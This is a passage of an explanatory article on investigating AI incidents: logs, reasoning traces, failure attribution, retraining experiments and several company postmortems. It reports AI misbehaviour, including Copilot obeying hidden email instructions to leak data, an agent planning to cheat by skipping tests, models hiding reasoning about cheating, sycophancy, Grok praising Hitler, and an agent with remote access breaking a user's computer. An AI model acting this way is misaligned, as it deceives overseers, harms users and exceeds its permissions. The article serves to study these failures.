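| System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, system artefacts such as code | System factors |
| User prompts, outside information such as web pages, and records about tools (version, permissions, state, errors) | Contextual factors |
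| Written reasoning, responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers, settings, access to the model itself | All three |

The settings and the access are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident. The scheme's entry for user prompts seems too narrow because it ties them only to contextual factors, when someone would also have to read the patient's message to tell that the assistant had overlooked a symptom.

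EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's AI assistant 365 Copilot, shows how much an analyst can learn without such records. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot leak confidential data without the user doing anything. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing its work. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it.

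Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the scaffolding had caught neither the malicious email nor the disclosure, but not how the scaffolding worked or what sorts of email would succeed. They also couldn't identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. The repair depends on which error occurred, since labelling outside text more clearly might fix the first but do little about the second. To find out, they would want the detailed activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix.

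### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can help show why a model acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But a trace is text generated by the same model, not a record of the computation behind the answer, and it can omit factors that determined the answer.

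In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that changed its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

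If a trace doesn't mention an influence, that is therefore only weak evidence that the influence had no effect. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the patient's remark swayed the assistant, and the trace doesn't mention the remark. If the model's traces mention such influences a quarter of the time when they have an effect, and never when they don't, the probability falls only to about 43 per cent. Both models date from early 2025 and the rates for newer ones may differ, so an investigator would do better to measure the rate for the model in question, using planted hints of the same kind.

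A trace that does mention the remark is better evidence, though it still needs a replay without the remark to confirm it. Traces are also more reliable when the model could not have reached the answer without written working, as in a long calculation, but telling a patient that she can wait requires no such working. How the developer treated traces in training also matters. Ezell and colleagues report a finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

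### Finding the agent and the step

When a system consists of several agents, for example one that plans and others that browse the web or write code, an investigator has to find out which agent went wrong, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs, 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of agents, and the rest from teams that an algorithm put together. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the logs. In each log, they applied a but-for test to single steps to find the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

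Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent, and named the right one in 53.5 per cent of cases, but on average it did worse than random guessing at identifying the step. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for steps, and found the right one in 14.2 per cent of cases. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are few to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 to 5.7 agents per run, and notes that a judge "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason".

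Results have improved a good deal since. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to trace the wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information, noting where errors entered, spread or were corrected. It also searches separately for agents stuck in fruitless loops. GPT-4o then judges which of at most four candidate steps, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on the activations of a model that reads the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes results from simply prompting recent models.

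| Method | Agent, hand-crafted (%) | Step, hand-crafted (%) | Agent, algorithm-generated (%) | Step, algorithm-generated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (2025) | 53.4 | 3.5 | 51.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32.8 | 8.8 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, tracing how errors spread (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Network trained on activations (2026) | – | 33.3 | – | 45.4 |
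| Claude Opus 5, prompt only (2026) | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

The two GPT-4o rows from 2025 are for judges that did not have the correct answer to the task. Zheng and colleagues' highest step scores were 39.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 28 hand-crafted logs and 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra on the other 63 logs. On 28 logs, a score of 35.7 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the table can't establish whether Opus 5 with a plain prompt is better than the more elaborate methods. Even the best tools miss the marked step about half the time on short logs and more often on long ones.

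Jin and colleagues also report 91.4 per cent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but they trained their network for that test on other runs from the same benchmark. On the original Who&When, the network scored 33 to 45 per cent after training on a separate dataset. An investigator facing an unfamiliar system is closer to the second situation.

More complete logs improve step accuracy. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it was 76 per cent higher with full records of a run than with the agents' outputs alone, but still only 30.3 per cent. Being able to rerun the system raised it by a further 10 per cent.

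Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases in *DoVer* and judged the marked step uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answers matched the key in 53 per cent of the clear cases and 7 per cent of the uncertain ones. In one run, the planning agent told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so blaming only one would be arbitrary. Several runs also contained more than one attempt at the task, each with its own mistake.

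The definition of a decisive error is also a problem, because it affects which mistakes count. In Zhang and colleagues' version, correcting a step also means adjusting the later steps so that they are correct, so an early mistake easily counts as decisive. It would count less often under Jin and colleagues' definition, in which the agents carry on from the corrected step and can make new mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it, which need not be the same step.

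Ma and colleagues treat any attribution made from a log alone as an untested hypothesis. To test it, they edit the suspect instruction or plan, keep everything before it, and rerun the system from that point. On Magentic-One, this made 18 to 28 per cent of failed runs succeed. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the hypotheses, leaving the rest undecided. Sometimes several edits each made the same run succeed, so there may be no single step responsible for a failure. Since a rerun can succeed by luck, an investigator should also rerun the unedited version from the same point and compare how often each version succeeds.

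### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could help when transcripts and traces aren't enough to identify the near mechanism. If the clinic's model represented the symptoms as urgent in its activations but told the patient to wait, that would suggest the error was in its decision-making rather than its understanding.

Zheng and colleagues found a gap of this sort in models that judge other systems' logs. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the failing step. With a small Qwen model of 7 billion weights, the probe found the step in 47.6 per cent of algorithm-generated logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 per cent. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from logs with the right step marked and the prompted models did not. A probe may also learn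 where in a log the marked steps tend to fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends crediting a method only with what it adds to the best rule based on position alone. Always naming the first step scores about 16 per cent on these logs, so this particular rule can't explain the probe's result.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Zheng and colleagues went further by identifying components whose attention tended to fall on the failing step, then pushing the model's output towards the step those components favoured. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 30.2 per cent. The result confirms that the information is usable. It does not confirm that a failure to use it caused the original wrong answers, because pushing the output towards a good guess from any source would also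 have raised the score.

The activation-copying experiment in *When Truth Is Overridden* comes closer to what an incident investigator needs because it changed the harmful behaviour itself, although most of the Llama model's sycophancy remained. Few outside investigators could try this on a commercial model because they don't have access to its activations. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers provide this access for severe incidents, either on their own premises or through a special interface.

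## Tracing a behaviour to training choices

To measure the effect of the approval reward, an investigator needs a version of the clinic's model that the developer trained without it. The clinic can't make one. The original training run is over, and it left behind a set of weights in which the effects of every example and every reward are mixed together. Repeating a full run is usually far too expensive to do for one incident. The parts of training also interact, so a reward that does no harm beside a strong reward for accuracy may do harm once another change weakens that reward. (For the same reason, it is hard to give each part a share of the blame.)

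Outside researchers seldom have the materials to trace a model's behaviour to training choices. Xiao and Aranguri, whose work is discussed below, studied the OLMo models because no other recent, competitive family of open models came with its training data and intermediate versions.

The best evidence comes from retraining the model with one thing changed. If nobody can do that, an investigator can estimate which training examples influenced the behaviour, or compare versions of the model that the developer saved during training.

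### Retraining with one thing changed

Researchers have the resources to repeat fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

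*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions picked after the event, but 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Incident investigators face the same selection problem, since they start from a conversation they noticed because it went wrong. They should also measure how often the behaviour occurs in conversations they didn't choose for that reason.

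Betley and colleagues trained two kinds of control model. One learned from the same requests, answered with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in that data had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned.

The teaching control is the more informative of the two. The answers were identical, so the insecure code alone can't have caused the misalignment. The cause was insecure code combined with a request that gave no reason for it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request lets a model account for the code without assuming that the assistant means harm. The control fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of requests differ in other ways too. For example, the user in the teaching version knows that the code is unsafe.

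Later work casts some doubt on the control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching data seven times with different random seeds. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, each answered 100 times. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this text. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the model trained on the teaching data was clearly worse than the model before fine-tuning, and concludes that the control is "a graded quantity, not a floor". So the teaching request greatly reduced the effect of the insecure code on the standard questions, but in at least one model some of that effect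 remained in contexts that resembled the training data.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed a still smaller part of the training. They kept the insecure code and the requests, added a short system prompt to every training example, and then tested the model without that prompt. In one version, they told the model that its code often had a subtle error. In another, nearly identical version, they replaced that remark with one that users often ask for code. Only the first version greatly reduced broad misalignment, so the mere presence of extra text can't explain the result. With a more general prompt describing the assistant as malicious, the models still wrote insecure code after training, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the code less surprising to the model, so training changes its general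 behaviour less. They suspect the teaching requests worked the same way.

Training on harmless data also produced emergent misalignment. In that data, the assistant expressed odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. An investigator who searched the dataset for harmful examples would have found none.

These results don't necessarily hold for other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice on 5,400 coding examples, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat worse. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both runs. Several others showed it in only one run, although the training setup was the same. Anyone who retrains a model to test a cause therefore has to repeat the training, as with a replay.

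It also matters whether the researchers set the difference between two runs or found it afterwards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models became more misaligned in runs where they learned to cheat their reward, but not in runs where they never did. Whatever made some runs learn to cheat might also have made them misaligned, so this comparison could be confounded. The paper's other comparison avoids this problem because the researchers set the difference themselves. They added prompts to training that presented the cheating as acceptable, and misalignment stayed close to the level of the runs that never cheated.

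#### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

The experiment closest to the clinic's T is in Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, objected to each answer in 11 different ways, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, switched 12 per cent of the time after it had learned from examples of good answers. It switched 32 per cent of the time after the next stage, preference training, in which the developer shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

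In about half of the pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred answer and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent.

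The swap changed a single setting, but that setting controlled everything the pairs taught, including which answers were better written, so the swap alone doesn't show that the difference in sycophancy caused the effect. Fifteen further training runs with other pairs of source models provide stronger evidence. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the resulting model tended to be, and this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Training on only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between preferred and rejected answers accounted for much of it.

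### Estimating the influence of training examples

Retraining can show that a dataset mattered without showing which examples in it mattered. To find out directly, somebody would have to train the model once for every example left out. Influence functions are a way of estimating the result from the finished model. In the form used by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, the formula is

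dφ/dwₘ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how likely the assistant is to tell the patient that she can wait. The left-hand side is the change in φ per unit of extra weight on training example m. Reading from the right:

- ∇ℓₘ, the gradient of the model's error on example m, gives the change in that error for a tiny change in each of the model's weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average error over all the examples. Where the curvature is steep, the other examples hold the model's weights firmly in place.
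- −H⁻¹∇ℓₘ is the resulting shift in the model's weights.
- ∇φ converts that shift into a change in the behaviour.

A positive result means that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Some papers estimate the effect of removing the example, which reverses the sign.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its prediction, and training on the examples 1, 2 and 6 sets that prediction to their average, 3. With half the squared difference as the error, H is 1, the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the influence of that example on the prediction is +3. Removing the example takes away its weight of one third, so the formula estimates that the prediction will fall by 1, to 2. The prediction actually falls to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated fall is in the right direction but too small, because the formula describes slight changes in an example's weight and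 removal is a large change.

#### Cost and assumptions

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. This makes H far too large to compute and invert, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Leaving it out amounts to checking whether the training example and the behaviour pull the model's weights in similar directions.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula also depends on assumptions that usually don't hold for language models. It assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, but developers normally stop earlier. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates. Even an exact calculation for single examples can miss effects that appear only when many examples are removed together.

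Such scores need checking against retrained models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes one standard check, which is to train models on random subsets of the data and see whether the scores predict their outputs. Another check is whether examples already known to support an answer rank near the top by score. Results have been mixed, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted language models' training data.

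Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that had a certain grammatical feature, or supported a certain fact, from a training set and confirmed that a model trained on the rest failed to learn that feature or fact. They then checked whether the removed sentences received high influence scores for a model trained on the full set. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they often lacked the feature itself, and the results varied with the setting. The models were small, about the size of GPT-2, but the results still suggest that a high score identifies an example worth reading without showing what about the example mattered.

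#### Removing the examples and training again

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 per cent of its answers to general questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, repeating this 12 times for each way of choosing which fifth to remove. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent, presumably because the remaining examples had a stronger effect on average. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports the same pattern on other datasets.

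So the scores contain real information about causes, but the model was nearly as misaligned without the 1,180 examples that supposedly mattered most. Almost any single example would fail the but-for test, because thousands of others were enough to produce the behaviour. The cause is therefore the set of examples as a whole, as it was with the two huntsmen.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, had more success with a behaviour that arose by accident in OLMo 2. The model had begun to comply with some harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. Xiao and Aranguri recorded how the model's activations differed between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers differed in a similar way. The closest matches were mostly mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as preferred. The table gives the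 percentage of harmful answers after they removed some of the 378,341 training pairs and retrained the model. With no pairs removed, it was 7.6 per cent.

| Pairs removed | Chosen at random | Ranked by gradients | Ranked by activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| 12,000 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The gradient ranking, which is related to influence functions, worked well at first but got worse as the researchers removed more pairs. The random column shows roughly how much the result can change when the removed pairs have no special connection with the behaviour. Reversing the labels on the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations worked better still and left 1.7 per cent. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking the whole dataset costs about $30 by activations, $320 by gradients and $500 with a language model as judge, excluding retraining.

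Blank and colleagues tried the same activation method on sycophancy in OLMo 3, but removing 60,000 highly ranked pairs did not reduce the behaviour. They also checked the dataset for obvious causes, but only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to a false correction. The preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9 against 6.4 per cent). Yet about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could have discarded more than 70 per cent of the data without removing the sycophancy.

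In OLMo 2, an investigator could identify a set of mislabelled examples and recommend correcting them. In OLMo 3, the cause was the choice of which models wrote the answers, and a list of bad examples would not show this. If the clinic's developer said it had read its training data and found nothing that rewarded agreement over accuracy, that would therefore be weak evidence against T.

Sometimes it is useful to trace a behaviour to a group of training examples, rather than to a single example or the whole dataset. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that traces surprising behaviours to particular blocks of training data. In one case, a model rejected true statements when they came in a certain question format. Developers assemble training data from many separate collections, and a model can learn accidental features of a collection along with its intended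 lesson.

### Comparing saved versions of the model

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing each one shows when a behaviour appeared, which can rule out some causes with little effort. OLMo 3's sycophancy rose during preference training and then stayed level through the final stage, so that stage did not cause the rise.

The method is weaker at showing what did cause a behaviour, because it can't separate the changes made between two checkpoints. In Tülu 3, another open model that Blank and colleagues tested, sycophancy fell slightly during preference training, so preference training as such doesn't explain the result in OLMo 3. When they reran this stage of Tülu 3's training using answers from the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B pair, sycophancy more than doubled. The source of the answers made the difference, which nobody could have learned from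 Tülu 3's original checkpoints.

Checkpoints are more useful for finding how much training a behaviour needs. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every five steps in runs of about 40 steps. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task by step 8 without a significant rise in misalignment compared with its secure-code counterpart. It then deteriorated sharply. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, the last safe checkpoint had on average learned 93 per cent of the task. The decision to keep training was itself a cause in these runs, since stopping earlier would have avoided most of the harm. The timing varied a lot, though. One run of a Qwen model stayed safe until step 12, and another run of the same model until step 24.

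### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's investigation of its sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-known attempt by a company to trace a harmful behaviour to its own training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

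Its claims have very different support:

| Claim | Support in OpenAI's accounts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Behaviour before and after release | Observed, though OpenAI gave no rates |
| Training included a new reward from user ratings | OpenAI's knowledge of its own training | Documented |
| Each change looked beneficial alone | Separate tests before OpenAI combined them | Tested, but probably not for sycophancy |
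| The changes did harm in combination | An "early assessment" | Conjecture |
| They weakened the main reward signal | What OpenAI "believed" | Conjecture |
| User memory makes sycophancy worse | Some individual cases | No evidence of a general effect |

The third row gives a reason to doubt the fourth. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its deployment process, so a change could look beneficial and still make the model more sycophantic. The changes may have been harmful only in combination, or the new reward may have been enough by itself. Settling this would require eight training runs, one for each combination of the three named changes. Neither account reports such an experiment.

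The evaluations that OpenAI did run on fixed datasets looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new model in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Such comparisons rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added as a reward. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model would do well in such a comparison, so it was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI itself concluded that the comparison lacked the right signals.

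Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. The training changes and the launch were separate causes of what users experienced. The model would presumably not have been unusually sycophantic without the training changes, and users would not have encountered the sycophancy if OpenAI had not launched the model.

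OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version. This removed all of the update's changes at once, so it supports the claim that the update was responsible but doesn't show which change was.

### A quirk traced to one reward

OpenAI had better evidence in a case it described a year later in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. By GPT-5.4, investigators had noticed that the word was especially common in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That setting produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or nearly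 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The setting's system prompt called for playful language, which could also have explained this concentration. To check whether training played a part, OpenAI compared how its various reward signals scored answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit. The answers had to be to the same task because the reward might otherwise only have favoured tasks in which creatures naturally come up.

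The habit also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked answers with and without the prompt during training and found that creature words increased in nearly the same proportion in both. It inferred that the habit had spread from one setting to the other, perhaps partly because developers reused the model's own answers as later training examples. A search of the training data for GPT-5.5 found many such examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins.

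OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding assistant. The audit is direct evidence that the reward favoured creature words, which is more than OpenAI could show for GPT-4o. OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without the reward, so the size of the reward's effect and how the habit spread remain inferences.

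### The experiment for T

In the clinic example, the developer would train two models from the version it saved just before introducing the approval reward. One would be trained with all the original rewards and the other with all but the approval reward, using the same data and amount of training. The developer would give both models the clinic's system prompt from that Saturday, which lacked the line about urgent symptoms, and test them on many urgent conversations. The first model would yield the 0.30 rate in the clinic's table and the second the 0.12 rate. Testing both again with the line added would yield the other two rates.

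The developer should train each model more than once, because the margins of error for 200 replays account for random variation in the replies but not in training. If repeated training with the same recipe gave rates with a standard deviation of 0.04, variation in training alone would give the difference of 0.18 a margin of error of about ±0.11 with one model of each kind. With five of each, that margin would be about ±0.05.

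The finding should also include what replaced the approval reward. Giving that reward's weight to accuracy, rather than just dropping the reward, might lower the rate below 0.12.

If the developer won't retrain the model, it could still test the saved version from before the approval reward. That version would also lack everything else the model learned afterwards, so a lower rate of false reassurance would show that the cause lay somewhere in the later training, but not that it was T. The clinic could commission a cheaper experiment that trains an open model with and without a reward for user approval. This could show that such a reward can produce false reassurance, but it would not supply the 0.12, because a different model might respond to the reward much more or less strongly.

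## Tracing a failure to deployment conditions

The clinic can't retrain the developer's model, but it can change almost everything around it. To test a deployment condition, an investigator replays the case on the same model with only that condition changed, and compares the failure rates. Sometimes a company has already made this comparison by accident, because it offers the same model through two products or on two kinds of server. If only one product or kind of server fails, the model's weights can't explain the difference. But the comparison only measures the condition's effect on that model, and another model might not have failed under the same condition.

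### The conditions to check

| Condition | Typical fault | Evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A line is missing, badly worded or in conflict with another | The failure rate changes when the investigator removes or restores single lines |
| Permissions and tools | The system has more access than its task needs, or a tool it needs is unavailable | The failure stops or becomes rarer with less access or a working tool |
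| Surrounding software | The scaffolding cuts or loses part of what the model should receive | The failure becomes rarer when the model receives the full text |
| Serving infrastructure (the computers and programs that run the model) | Some servers run the model incorrectly | The same model gives worse answers to the same inputs on some servers than on others |
| Human review | Nobody checks the output, or somebody checks it too late | Reviewers who see the same output catch the mistake in time |
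| Use outside the intended purpose | People use the system for tasks that nobody planned or tested | The system fails more often on those tasks than on the planned ones |

Permissions pass the but-for test too easily, because an AI system can't do harm with a tool it can't access. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that changed settings until the computer no longer worked. The agent could not have done this damage without the access, but it is more useful to ask whether the task needed so much access.

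Companies sometimes describe use outside the intended purpose as "user error". If the clinic had meant its assistant only for booking appointments, it could call it user error when a patient described her pain. But if many patients describe their symptoms to the assistant, that is an ordinary condition of the deployment, and the clinic could have tested for it.

### The Grok incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. Twice in 2025 xAI traced offensive replies to changed instructions.

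On 14 May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement from xAI, which said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The behaviour lasted a few hours, and xAI reversed the change.

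The second change went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI took it offline after the update had been live for 16 hours.

xAI then ran experiments, including ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see what changes. It identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Somebody who only read the instructions would probably have blamed the first line and passed over the other two. xAI gave no failure rates, so outsiders can't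 tell how much each line contributed. The fact that the behaviour stopped is weaker evidence than the experiments, because xAI also restructured the whole system before bringing Grok back.

The changed instructions don't explain why the model complied. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in the sense that the update didn't change the model, but the model could still have played a part. A model that refused to praise Hitler whatever the tone of the conversation would not have done so in the same 16 hours, even with the changed instructions. Musk himself said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

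In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, points further back, to language models' initial training on unfiltered online text. This training may help explain why Grok could produce such replies, but most chatbots share it, so it can't explain why Grok produced them and others did not. A better test would be to give the same instructions and posts to several other models and to earlier versions of Grok's model.

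A changed instruction also doesn't explain why an employee was able to change it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that somebody had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an incident in February. In May xAI promised further checks, but the old instructions went live less than two months later. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked the company which checks it had introduced. If the July update went through those checks, they were too weak to catch it.

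### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the company's serving infrastructure.

| Fault | Models affected | When | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user |
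| Wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; until 2 September for Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| Bug in the selection of the next word | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; until 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The most probable word sometimes dropped out |

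The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across servers, and in the worst hour of 31 August the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. The fault caused the misrouting, and the change made it up to twenty times as common. Anthropic was slow to connect the surge in complaints with the change because the change looked so ordinary.

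The complaints seemed to contradict one another. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests tended to go there too, so one person could have a bad session while another noticed nothing. The other two faults produced different symptoms in different models, and together the three faults looked like a random decline.

Anthropic's first explanation covered only part of the problem. In a notice quoted by the software developer Willison, the company said that a faulty rollout of the software that runs its models had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and that it had reversed the rollout. The dates match those of the second fault. The explanation may have been correct for that model, but the other two faults were still active.

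An earlier workaround had also hidden the third fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable next word occasionally vanished from the model's choices when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they found what they believed was the root cause: parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and so ranked different words highest. They fixed this and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. By the but-for test, their correct repair caused the new failures, but undoing it would only have hidden the bug again.

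Differences in symptoms, models, platforms and dates helped to separate the faults. The stray characters, for example, never appeared on other companies' platforms. For the third fault, engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. The bug may still have affected Sonnet 4, because its effects depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

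### A similar case in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes them:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug into sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From then on, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once.
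- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short.

Customers who sent requests to the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. This suggested that the cause was in the surrounding software and instructions rather than in the weights or the servers.

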